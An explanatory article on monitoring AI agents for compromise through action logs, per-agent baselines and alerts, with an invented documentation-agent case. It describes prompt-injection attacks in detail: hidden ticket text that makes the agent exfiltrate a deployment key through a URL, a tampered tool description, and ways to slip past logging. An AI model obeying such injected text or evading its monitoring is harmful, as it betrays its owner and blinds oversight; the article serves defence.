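# Monitoring AI agents for signs of compromise: action logs, baselines and alerts on unusual pages and web addresses

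## What a monitored agent does and how it can be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. Workplace agents commonly have tools for reading messages, searching internal documents, opening web addresses and writing pages. Such an agent reads text from strangers and acts with permissions its owner gave it, so a stranger who puts instructions in that text may be able to make the agent misuse those permissions. Monitoring means recording what the agent does, comparing new activity with its usual activity, and alerting a person when the two differ by a set amount.

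An invented documentation agent at a software company turns support tickets into pages of the company wiki, which is divided into spaces, each with its own pages and permissions. Over 50 working days the agent created 600 pages: 420 in the Support space, 150 in Releases and 30 in Team Docs. It averaged 12 pages a day, with a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6). It also makes about 200 web requests a day. The figures are invented too, but the agent is realistic. Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence, offers a connection that lets Anthropic's Claude summarise tickets and create wiki pages, in bulk on request. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

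### An ordinary session

A session is all the steps an agent takes on one request or scheduled run. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that exported reports open as blank files, and a support engineer asks the agent to document the fix. The agent makes four tool calls. A tool call is one request to a tool, including its arguments and result.

1. It calls "read ticket" with the ticket's number and gets back the customer's text.
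2. It calls "search wiki" with the words "blank export" and finds two old pages, neither of which covers the fault.
3. It calls "open URL" with a link from the ticket, which leads to the company's own product manual.
4. It calls "create page" with a space (Support), a title and a body.

The agent then tells the engineer that the page is ready.

A log is a chronological record of such events. The wiki keeps an audit log, a service's record of who did what and when, and the new page adds a line to it. The software that runs the agent can also keep a trace, the linked record of one session's model calls, tool calls and results. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that a trace has to hold more than an ordinary software log.

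### The same session with a hidden instruction

Suppose the ticket ends with a paragraph in white text on a white background. The engineer sees only the original complaint, but the model also receives the hidden text. The paragraph contains instructions for the agent to search the wiki for "deployment key", add whatever it finds to a web address the attacker controls, open that address, and leave a page in Team Docs with a link to the attacker's site.

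This is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Sending the key to the attacker's address is exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere its owner did not approve. The agent is now compromised, meaning it acts for someone other than its owner or user. A stolen credential or a tampered tool can also compromise an agent.

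| Step | Ordinary session | With the hidden instruction | Difference in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Customer's text | Customer's text and the hidden paragraph | None, unless the log keeps the full result |
| Search wiki | "blank export" | "blank export", then "deployment key" | One extra call; the odd query shows only if the log keeps arguments |
| Open URL | Product manual | Product manual, then a long address on an unknown domain | A first-seen domain |
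| Create page | One page in Support | The same page, then one in Team Docs | A second page, in a space the agent seldom uses |
| Final message | "The page is ready" | "The page is ready" | None |

First-seen describes a space, tool or domain that the agent has not used before within the comparison period. The unknown domain is the clearest sign in the table, and the extra page is a weak one. Team Docs received one page in twenty over the 50 days, so a write there is uncommon but not new, and 13 pages in a day instead of 12 is unremarkable when the standard deviation is 6. An instruction to write forty pages, or to write in the Finance space, would be far easier to notice, but the attacker chooses which instruction to give and therefore which of these signs appear in the log.

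*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack close to the one in this session. An outsider submitted a malicious support ticket. When a support engineer processed it with a model connected to Atlassian's MCP server, the model carried out the planted instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. No unfamiliar domain appears in this attack, because the data leaves through a system the company uses every day. The researchers also sketch a noisier attack, in which the injected text adds the same comment, with a link to a fake wiki page, to every open issue. That attack would leave a burst of near-identical writes. The researchers work for Cato Networks, which sells controls for this kind of traffic, and their demonstration shows that the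 attack is possible but not how often it happens. The software developer Simon Willison commented that a single connection combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out, and he considers any such combination insecure by design.

A tampered tool can leave even fewer visible signs. Microsoft describes an attack pattern in which a finance agent uses an approved outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An attacker edits the service's description, the text the agent reads to learn how to call it, and adds a hidden instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. An analyst then asks a routine question and gets an answer that shows no sign of the attack. The agent has used a permitted tool, the analyst's own permissions and an approved destination, so the only anomaly is that the call carries more data than it should.

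The timing of the odd steps matters too. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic sessions for testing detectors. It describes a typical successful injection as a normal start, a poisoned result in the middle, and then steps that serve the attacker. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on a detector trained on those sessions, distinguishes three kinds of hijack. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial one, the agent complies for a step or two and then recovers. In a delayed one, it carries on with its task and acts on the injection several steps later. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of each session caught 88.0% of the full hijacks, 8.2% of the partial ones and 23.1% of the delayed ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran that classifier to check that surface cues alone could not solve their benchmark,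 so other detectors may do better, but the figures suggest that partial and delayed hijacks are harder to catch. The invented session above is closest to a partial hijack, since the ticket still gets its page.

### From records to alerts

People were looking for abuse in usage records long before language models existed. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, then at SRI International, published "An Intrusion-Detection Model". She assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in its audit records can reveal abuse even when nobody has a description of the attack in advance. Her model keeps statistical profiles of how each user behaves towards files, programs and devices, measuring how many times something happens, how long passes between two events and how much of a resource the user consumes. The system checks each new audit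 record against these profiles. In one of her tests, a value is abnormal if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean of earlier values. One of her examples is an employee who leaks documents by sending them to a remote printer that he does not normally use, much as the documentation agent might send them to an unknown web domain.

Denning's profile would now be called a baseline, a description of an agent's normal behaviour that new behaviour is compared with. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from the baseline by more than a set amount, whatever its cause. An alert notifies a person of an anomaly or a breach of a fixed rule.

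Two measures describe how good the alerts are, and people easily confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions or days that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. Suppose that in the next 50 working days the documentation agent is compromised on one day, and that the detector raises an alert on that day and on four harmless ones. The false positive rate is 4 out of 49, about 8%. Precision is 1 out of 5, or 20%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the relation between the two:

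precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of sessions (in this example, days) with a real attack, TPR the share of those that raise an alert, and FPR the false positive rate. With π at 0.02, TPR at 1 and FPR at 4/49, the formula gives the same 20%. If attacks become rarer while the detector stays as it is, precision falls.

Denning's assumption partly holds for agents. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, as Abbasi and colleagues observe, so the record of tool calls is the natural place to look for signs of compromise. But the calls may be routine, as nearly all of them were in Microsoft's finance example.

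Normal behaviour also looks different when the user is a program. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security officer at Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, lists the habits that employee monitoring has relied on, such as predictable hours, a consistent set of applications and familiar locations. An agent may legitimately run at three in the morning, contact dozens of services within seconds and produce more output than any employee could. Typing speed, which some systems use to tell people apart, can't be measured when a whole page arrives in a single call. The article concludes that an agent's activity has to be compared with that specific agent's past behaviour, which is sensible even though Exabeam has a commercial interest in the subject. For the documentation agent, that means tracking the spaces it writes in, the number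 of pages it creates, the domains it contacts and the usual order of its steps.

### Four causes of the same anomaly

An anomaly alone doesn't show what caused it. For example, if the wiki's audit log showed 35 new pages in Team Docs on one Tuesday, more than the agent created there in the whole 50 days, there would be at least four possible explanations.

An agent can be compromised through instructions in a ticket, such as an instruction to copy internal pages into a space that outside contractors can read. Compromise also includes a thief using the agent's credential while the agent itself is idle.

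Misuse by the user can leave the same log entries as a hijacking. For example, an employee about to leave the company might ask the agent to copy restricted release notes to a place where he can download them. The agent is acting for its user, so it hasn't been hijacked, but the user is breaking the owner's rules.

An agent can also make mistakes or overreach on its own. For example, "create page" returns an error after the page already exists, and the agent tries again 34 times. Or the engineer asks it to tidy one page and it rebuilds the whole space. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that another collection of agent sessions contains data exfiltration, privilege escalation and destructive actions that started in the agent, without any injected text. Therefore, even a harmful action does not by itself identify the cause.

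Last, the work may have changed. For example, the team may have decided on Monday to move its old documents into the wiki without telling whoever watches the alerts.

The trace can often distinguish some of these causes. Retries tend to have identical titles, an abusive request appears at the start of the session, and injected text should appear in something the agent read before its first odd step. A change of work can be harder to confirm, since the only evidence of the decision may be a meeting or a calendar entry. Each cause needs a different remedy. Injected text calls for withdrawing a credential and quarantining a ticket, an abusive request for speaking to the employee's manager, retries for repairing the software, and a change of work for updating the baseline.

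Harmless sessions that resemble attacks can trigger false alarms. The AgentDrift collection includes such lookalikes, for example a session in which the agent must handle a legitimate email containing a security warning. A language model that reviewed the labels mistook some of these sessions for attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector on the collection, it flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the lookalikes. It also flagged 21.8% of the sessions in which the agent met an injection and refused it. Those alerts are false alarms for compromise, but an owner would probably still want them because someone had planted an attack.

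### What monitoring adds to other precautions

Atlassian tells customers who connect agents over MCP to log all AI actions and watch for anomalies, as they would with any critical service. It also recommends least privilege (giving the agent only the access and tools it needs), human approval before any action that changes data, and supply-chain controls (vetting every source of tools and fixing its version so that it cannot change unnoticed). *Security best practices for Agent connections*, from Notion, which also makes shared workspaces, focuses on prevention through using only trusted servers, limiting data and tools, and requiring human confirmation by default for every tool that does more than read. The closest it comes to monitoring is a check that the results of tool calls match what the tool is supposed to do.

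Both lists reasonably put prevention first, but each measure leaves a gap in the documentation agent's case. Least privilege can keep the agent out of Finance, but the agent still needs the right to create pages and open addresses to do its job, and the hidden instruction used exactly those rights. A person could approve 12 pages a day, but nobody will review 200 web requests a day with any attention. A rule that requires confirmation only when a tool does more than read may also let "open URL" through, even though an address can carry data out. Vetting the tools doesn't protect the agent from instructions hidden in the text of a ticket.

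Filtering incoming text can't fully prevent prompt injection either. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by enforcing a boundary between commands and data. A language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He advises owners to treat it as a residual risk, know what normal operation looks like, and log enough to identify suspicious activity.

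Monitoring lets the owner look across many steps and sessions, which a person approving one call at a time cannot do. It may also give early warning. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can expose it before it works. After an attack, the owner can use a good trace to find which pages to remove and which ticket to distrust. Monitoring usually cannot prevent the first loss, because an alert on a finished session arrives after the key has been leaked. People in the field disagree about how much to rely on detection.

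All of this depends on the log attributing the agent's actions to the agent, which a shared account can prevent. Atlassian warns that when a tool connects to its MCP server with an API token (a long-lived password for programs), the audit log may show one service account instead of the individual people who used the tool. If the documentation agent shares such an account with two other programs, the log mixes the agent's 12 pages a day with theirs, and nobody can tell what is normal for it.

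## Choosing what to record and where

A company can record its documentation agent's actions in the runtime (the software that runs the agent), at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and in the service that carries out the action, such as the wiki. Each record includes something the others leave out, and a compromised agent could alter some of these records more easily than others.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and compared logging methods by ten criteria. Three cover where a method records: across a whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, or at exchanges between agents and other systems. Five cover what it records: the run's context (which agents took part and in what state), inputs and results, figures such as time and cost, any reasoning the model wrote out, and permissions. The last two cover how it captures events, either from inside the runtime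 or by intercepting them at a boundary such as a gateway.

### Runtime, gateway and service

Recording in the runtime gives the fullest account of a session. The runtime already holds the engineer's request, the text of the ticket, the model's output and the result of every call, so it can save all of them in order under one session number. Most of the methods compared by Wang and colleagues work from inside the runtime. But a runtime records only its own activity. If a thief copies the agent's wiki credential and uses it from another computer, the runtime records nothing because no session took place.

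A compromised agent can alter the runtime's record only if its tools allow it. The documentation agent can only read tickets, search the wiki, open web addresses and create pages, so a hidden instruction can't make it edit a log file on the server. A coding agent that runs commands under a developer's account can change any file the developer can, possibly including its own log. An attacker who breaks into the server can switch off the recording, whatever tools the agent has.

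A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call and passes it on. It can record the tool, arguments, credential and result for several agents built on different software, and it can refuse a call before it runs. But it has no copy of the engineer's request or of what the model wrote between calls, and Wang and colleagues note that records made at a boundary need extra information to link them to the agent's activity. The simplest fix is for the runtime to attach its session number to every call. If the gateway runs on another machine under another account, the agent can't edit the gateway's log, although it still chooses what each call contains. The agent could also bypass the gateway if the network let it connect to the internet directly, so the company has to block every other route.

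Some software records activity at the boundary between a program and the operating system. This suits agents that start other programs, because those programs may do things that don't appear in any tool call. AgentSight, one of the methods in the survey, uses a Linux technique called eBPF to capture an agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's effects on the machine from outside the agent's program. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project for recording what software does, announced version 1.0 of a tool that also uses eBPF and needs no changes to an application's source code.

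The service's own log shows what changed. The wiki's audit log records a new page whether the agent, a thief or an employee created it, so it can reveal a stolen credential when the runtime and the gateway have nothing to record. The agent can't alter this log unless its account has administrator rights, which it doesn't need to write pages. But the audit log omits the ticket and the rest of the session. It also doesn't cover requests to an attacker's site, because the attacker owns the service that handles them. The gateway is the last place where the company can record web requests, and some requests bypass it, such as those that a model's provider makes from its own servers.

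The documentation agent therefore needs all three records, and the company needs a way to join them. The runtime can store the page number that "create page" returns, which should match the number in the wiki's audit log. Wang and colleagues found that few methods combine recording inside the runtime with recording at a boundary.

They also warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. Most of the methods they reviewed record inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer record permissions or reasoning. In the hijacked session, the agent makes seven tool calls. A log could record the exact duration and status of each call, but if it left out the text of the ticket, it would not show why the agent searched for "deployment key".

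### The fields of a record

The table shows two records from the hijacked session, one for the page the agent wrote in Team Docs and one for the request it made to the attacker's address. The values are fictional, and "example" stands in for a real domain ending.

| Field | Page creation | Web request | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 13 Oct 2026, 09:14:52.087 | 13 Oct 2026, 09:14:41.310 | Alerts on pages per day and on the order of steps |
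| Session and step | s-4821, step 7 | s-4821, step 5 | Alerts on the order of steps; checks for missing records |
| Agent | doc-agent | doc-agent | Every comparison with the agent's own baseline |
| On behalf of | E. Marsh, support engineer | E. Marsh, support engineer | Telling misuse by a user from compromise |
| Tool | "create page" | "open URL" | Alerts on first-seen tools |
| Arguments | Title "Export checklist"; body of 1,240 characters; fingerprint of the body | Method GET; no body | Alerts on repeated pages and on unusual amounts of data |
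| Target | Team Docs space | Domain collect.example | Alerts on first-seen or rarely used spaces and domains |
| Full address and redirects | None | Path and a 58-character query; one redirect, to cdn.collect.example | Alerts on long queries and on redirects to unfamiliar domains |
| Text read so far | Ticket 50718; three wiki pages; the product manual; the reply from collect.example | Ticket 50718; three wiki pages; the product manual | Finding the source of the instruction |
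| Result | Created page 8817 | Status 200 (success), 43 bytes | Alerts on failed calls; recognising retries |
| Permission used | Create pages in Team Docs | Open any public address | Alerts on actions outside the agent's rights |
| Model and prompt version | Model build 2026-08, prompt 14 | Model build 2026-08, prompt 14 | Renewing the baseline after an upgrade |

The source of the instruction is the hardest field to fill. Logging software can't detect which piece of text the model followed, but it can list everything the model had read by that step. An investigator might then have one ticket, three wiki pages and a manual to search for hidden text. Some methods reconstruct the agent's reasoning afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that works from the agent's inputs and outputs, and they point out that its result is an inference, further removed from what anyone observed.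 A company that uses such a method should store the reconstruction separately from the original record. Reasoning that the model wrote during the session may also be wrong about why it made a choice.

The log should record every address in a redirect chain, because a server can answer a request by sending the agent on to another address. An attacker might find a page on a well-known site that forwards visitors to any address, and plant a link to it. A log that kept only the requested address would then show a familiar domain, even though the data went to an unfamiliar one.

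The record also needs to name both the agent and the user. If it named only Marsh, the pages she writes by hand would mix with the agent's, and the baseline would describe neither. With only the agent's name, nobody could tell whether one employee was behind a series of strange requests. A scheduled run has no user, so the field should contain the name of the schedule, because an empty field would look the same as a lost value.

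A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text, so that identical texts give identical codes. If a fault makes the agent create the same page 34 times, all 34 records have the same fingerprint, so reviewers can spot the repetition without storing the page's text in the log. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely when one character changes, so finding near-identical pages requires a fingerprint designed to measure similarity.

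Changes to the tools need records too. Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a guide for the monitoring company Datadog, recommends that companies running their own MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to agents) log successful and failed logins, new and updated tools, every call with its parameters and errors, and every response with its status. A record of each change to a tool's description would show investigators when an attacker edited one, as in Microsoft's finance example.

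The layout of a log record affects how easily people can search it. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search and security software company logged its developers' use of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The first version of the log stored the details exactly as Cursor supplied them, nested three levels deep and structured differently for each type of event. Elastic found it miserable to build searches on this data, so it copied the tool name, command, file path and MCP server into fixed fields at the top of every record and kept the original data below them in case someone needed it.

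### OpenTelemetry's shared names

An alert written for one agent can work on another if both use the same field names. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for fields, including a set for generative AI. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation with named attributes and usually a link to the operation that started it. The hijacked session could appear as one `invoke_agent` span for the whole run, with seven `execute_tool` spans beneath it and further spans for model calls.

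OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes that match several rows of the table. `gen_ai.agent.name` and `gen_ai.agent.version` identify the agent, and `gen_ai.conversation.id` links the parts of a session. `gen_ai.request.model` gives the model the software requested, and a separate attribute gives the model that responded. The only attributes that an `invoke_agent` span must always include are the operation name and the model provider's name. Software should add the agent's name and version and the conversation ID when it has them. System instructions and messages sent to the model are opt-in, so software records them only if the owner turns this on.

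The opt-in rule protects private data, but under it a company can follow the conventions and still have no copy of the text that hijacked its agent. The documentation agent's owner would have to switch on content capture, at least for the results of "read ticket" and "open URL". The owner would also have to add custom attributes for details specific to its wiki, such as the target space.

The conventions remain unfinished. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and release 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Release 1.42.0 moved all the AI definitions into a separate repository in June 2026 so that the group in charge of them could work at its own pace (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). The old definitions remain only as pointers,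 and a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, has replaced the old main page. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still labels the conventions "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. On 23 October OpenTelemetry (2026) released another beta version of its Python package for recording AI calls.

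An alert can stop working without an error when a field is renamed. A rule that looks for `gen_ai.system` finds nothing once the software switches to the new name, and the empty result looks the same as a day without suspicious activity. To ease such changes, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing software to keep the old names by default and switch only when the owner changes a setting, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same thing. The owner should store the version of the conventions with each record and test every alert against a sample record after each software update.

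Two logs can also use the same field name for different things. Wang and colleagues note that log records in general can have the same structure but different meanings. A field called "user" might hold the engineer's name in the runtime's trace and a service account's name in the gateway's log. A program that joined the two without checking would count one person as two, or count twenty people who share an account as one.

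### What workplace products record

A company that buys its wiki has to work with the log the vendor provides. MCP supports logging, but Mooney points out that each server's provider decides how to implement it, so third-party logs differ in format and detail.

On all pricing plans, Atlassian records an event in the customer's audit log every time someone uses a tool through its MCP server. Each entry includes the tool name, the action and the user. That is enough to count pages and to notice when a tool is used for the first time, but not to distinguish a search for "blank export" from a search for "deployment key", because both use the same tool and action. The search words have to come from the runtime or the gateway. On a higher plan, the log also shows when someone first authorises the connection, but not when other users authorise it later.

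When each employee signs in, Atlassian's log lists an agent's calls under that employee's name, and a filter for MCP actions separates them from other actions. When the agent uses an API token, the log lists its calls under the token's account. Giving the documentation agent its own account would at least separate its activity from that of other programs, and the runtime could supply the name of the engineer behind each request. Administrators can also turn off token access.

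Notion's *Audit log* describes a more detailed record, available on the Enterprise plan. It has separate events for creating, editing, moving and exporting a page, for searching content, and for connecting an external AI tool. Administrators can filter by agent. For page events, they can see the audience, which ranges from private to published on the web. This would help them spot a page that an agent wrote for an outsider to read. The log keeps up to 365 days of history, but nothing from before the customer upgraded to the plan.

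Notion can also stream these events in real time to a SIEM, a system that collects security records from many sources and runs alerts on them. The stream contains metadata, such as who did what and when, but not page content, so it can't show that a new page links to an attacker's site. It also leaves out changes to organisation-wide settings and most of what administrators' programs do, and these remain in Notion's own log. Since 9 August 2026 the events have included the teamspace, Notion's name for a team's area of the workspace. A customer who wanted 50 working days of data by teamspace would have had to wait until mid-October.

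Each Notion workspace can send its stream to only one address. If the receiving system is down, Notion retries up to seven times over about 24 hours. A weekend-long outage could therefore leave a permanent gap in the stream, but the events would still be in Notion's own log, which the customer can export afterward to recover the missing events.

Microsoft collects agent records in Defender XDR, its system for detecting attacks across a company. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a guide from the security firm Compass Security, lists the agents that Defender covers: those built with Microsoft's own tools, those that other developers connect through Microsoft's Agent 365 software kit, and certain coding agents that run on employees' computers. A documentation agent built on other software would need the kit before Defender could follow it. Microsoft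 365 Copilot, the company's general assistant, isn't on the list, and its records go to a different product.

Each managed agent also receives its own identity in Microsoft's directory, with named owners, a record of sign-ins and a risk score. This solves the problem of shared accounts more cleanly than a token does, because no one else shares the agent's identity. Coverage depends on licences and settings, and the customer has to switch on prompt collection separately. Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from the prompts, a claim Scalzi repeats with some scepticism. For agents on employees' computers, Defender uses the logging points provided by the agent's maker, or inspects the agent's network traffic if there are none. This feature was still in a test version in early November 2026. Defender can also block some actions.

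### When the recorder fails

Someone has to decide in advance what the agent should do when logging fails. Elastic's system relies on hooks, points in the agent's loop where Cursor runs an outside program and passes it a description of the event. For some events, such as running a command or reading a file, Cursor waits for the program to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic's script returns "allow" first and then writes the record, so a fault in logging can't hold up a developer. If the script crashes before returning a response, Cursor goes ahead anyway, which is called failing open. The `failClosed` setting makes Cursor block the action instead.

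Elastic chose to fail open because it expected developers to remove anything that slowed them down. It accepts that a fault can, at worst, leave a record missing. In the first two months, it recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

If an agent fails open, meaning it keeps working when logging fails, the missing record may be the one that would have revealed a compromise. An attacker who discovers that a very long page title crashes the logging program could use one to get the agent to carry out a call that the runtime doesn't record. An agent that fails closed prevents this by stopping when logging fails, but then a full disk stops all work, and the same attacker can halt the agent whenever he likes.

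When logging fails, it makes sense to block the documentation agent's "create page" tool, since a help page can usually wait an hour. "Open URL" should stop too, because an address can carry data out of the company. "Read ticket" and "search wiki" could continue, because they don't change anything or send anything outside. The runtime can also write each record to its own disk before acting and forward it later, so that a short fault in the central log doesn't block any tools. An agent that people rely on minute by minute would justify a more lenient rule, with an alert as soon as records stop arriving.

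### Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Records are safest when they leave the agent's machine quickly. In Elastic's system, a developer on a Mac can change a log file they own before the software sends it, and a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. The central store should be append-only, meaning programs can add records but can't change or delete them until a set date. The agent's account needs only permission to add records. A different team from the one that runs the agent should control the deletion settings.

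A hash chain makes later changes visible. The store computes a fingerprint for each record from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone later removes the request to collect.example, every fingerprint after it stops matching. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute the chain from that point, so the company should copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour or so. A chain offers no protection against a record that was false when it arrived.

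The systems' clocks also have to agree. In the table, the agent opens the attacker's address at 09:14:41 and creates the Team Docs page 11 seconds later. If the wiki's clock were 20 seconds slow, the page would appear in its audit log at 09:14:32, before the web request, and an investigator might conclude that the two were unrelated. Servers can correct their clocks automatically over the network. The store can also add the time it received each record, so that a faulty clock shows up as a growing gap between the two times. Within a session, step numbers show the order of actions without relying on a clock. Every system should also use the same time zone, or a page written near midnight will count towards different days in different logs.

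Missing records are easy to overlook because an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry's November 2026 post "When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal" points out. During Elastic's own rollout, the deployment software reported success on every machine while no records arrived, because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts. Cursor also silently failed to run the script when its path contained a space.

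Several checks can reveal missing records. Step numbers show when a record is missing from the middle of a session, and a closing record with the total number of steps shows when one is missing from the end. The company can also compare sources each day. If the wiki's audit log has 13 new pages under the agent's account but the traces contain only 12 successful "create page" calls, either a trace is missing or someone else used the credential. Both possibilities deserve investigation. Without the comparison, the second would be hard to notice because 13 new pages is normal for one day.

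Missing records can also indicate a problem. For the documentation agent, a day without new pages is unusual but possible, while a working day with no web requests more likely means that the recorder has failed. Elastic likewise treats a developer's computer as needing a check if it is active but sends no events.

### Secrets, personal data and retention

A log that records everything will eventually record secrets. In the hijacked session, the agent put the deployment key in the query of the attacker's address. If the log kept the full address, anyone with access to the log could copy the key, so the table gives the query's length but not its content. Software can also search each record for known passwords and keys before saving it, and replace them with a label such as "deployment key". That label would be a good reason for an alert. But the search will miss the key if an attacker tells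 the agent to encode it first. Investigators may need the original address to find out what leaked, so the company could keep full addresses in a separate encrypted store that only investigators can open.

Tickets contain customers' names and complaints, and the log as a whole shows how individual employees work. Elastic recorded commands, file paths and tool names but no prompts, file contents or model responses. It restricted the records to the small team that runs the system and told staff beforehand what it would collect. Elastic acknowledges that, under this policy, a hidden instruction would show up only through what the agent did. For the documentation agent, this policy would remove the best evidence for telling a hijacked session from an employee's misuse. Keeping only the ticket's number isn't a full solution, since whoever planted the instruction may be able to edit or delete the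 ticket afterwards. A restricted copy of everything the agent read, kept for a few weeks, is a reasonable compromise. Any hidden instruction would still be in these copies, so it could also affect a language model used to review them.

How long to keep the records depends on their use. A baseline of 50 working days needs at least ten weeks of records. Elastic's script deletes files on developers' machines after 30 days, which is safe only because a central store holds the lasting copy. Investigators may need much older records, since an attack can stay hidden for months. In 50 working days the documentation agent produces about 10,000 web-request records and 600 page records, which take up very little space without the full texts. The owner could keep these records for a year, delete the texts after a few weeks, and suspend all deletion during an investigation.

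The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that writes help pages is unlikely to count as high-risk.

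## Setting a baseline for the number of pages created

The documentation agent creates 12 pages on an average day, but the average alone doesn't show whether 25 would be concerning. To decide, the owner has to choose what to count, how many past days to use, which days to treat separately, how to summarise the counts and where to set the limit.

### What to count

The count of pages created should come from the wiki's audit log, which also covers pages made with a stolen credential. It should include only pages that were successfully created, with failed attempts counted separately, because failed attempts can far outnumber successful ones. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports one setup in which 95.4% of the agent's 2,757 edit calls failed.

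If a wiki has several tools that create pages, such as one for importing files and one for duplicating a page, someone has to list them all, because guessing from the tools' names is unreliable. One of the detectors tested by Abbasi and colleagues treated a call as a write if the tool's name contained one of fourteen words such as "send" or "delete". Of the calls it marked, 95.7% did change something, but it found only 44% of the calls that did. These figures are approximate because an AI assistant labeled the calls used to check the detector.

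Each agent should have its own baseline. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* that generic thresholds lead to either false alarms or missed detections. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* gives the example of a coding agent that normally makes 5 tool calls in a session but makes 200 in a compromised one. A baseline for applications in general may not flag that increase. Some products use coarser baselines, such as the system described in Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, which compares a customer's whole account with its last 30 days. If the account contains many agents, 20 extra pages from one of them could go unnoticed in the total.

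A separate baseline for each user would make it easier to spot an employee who misuses the agent. But if the agent creates 12 pages a day for 20 engineers, that averages 0.6 pages per engineer, which is too few to show a pattern.

The owner can count pages per session, per hour or per day. An ordinary session of the documentation agent creates one page, so a session that creates six is odd even on a quiet day. But a session limit misses an attack that adds one page to each of fifteen sessions. Hourly counts give an earlier warning than daily ones, but the agent averages only 1.5 pages an hour over an eight-hour day, and three or four in an hour would often be harmless. Daily counts even out some of this hourly variation, and the alert can still go out as soon as the agent reaches the limit. The documentation agent could reasonably have both a daily limit and a low session limit.

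### How many days, and which days to keep apart

A longer baseline period makes the limit steadier but slower to adjust when the work changes. Public health agencies face the same tradeoff when they monitor daily patient counts for signs of an outbreak. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial patients to real counts from more than 600 American clinics and hospitals and measured how often each method detected them. With alerts held to 1% of days, extending the baseline from 7 days to 28 raised detection from 52.3% to 62.0% in military clinics and from 50.4% to 62.8% in hospital emergency departments.

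According to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, New York City's health department kept a 7-day baseline after finding that the longer periods hardly changed the prediction error on its own data. But Tokars and colleagues had also found no change in prediction error. Their improvement came from a more stable standard deviation, which determines how far the limit is from the mean.

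Fifty working days of data on the documentation agent include ten of each weekday. If the owner sets the limit at three standard deviations above the mean, chance variation in those 50 days could easily raise or lower that limit by three pages. With only ten days of data, it could shift by about six pages.

Some days differ so much in activity that they need separate baselines. In the military clinics, each weekday accounted for 16% to 21% of the week's visits and each weekend day for only 3% or 4%. Comparing weekdays only with weekdays raised detection from 62.0% to 77.0%. The emergency departments were about equally busy every day, and the same change slightly reduced detection because the baseline had to use older data. The owner should therefore split the data only where the log shows a clear difference.

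Scheduled runs are a likely place to find a baseline. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis of agents on a large production platform, found that work started by agents was spread more evenly over the day and varied less in size and timing than work started by users, which followed the working day. A nightly run that always creates three pages could have a limit of five. If its pages were counted together with those the engineers requested, a night with ten pages might go unnoticed. Frequent runs also build up a history quickly. A job that runs every half hour completes 50 runs in about a day.

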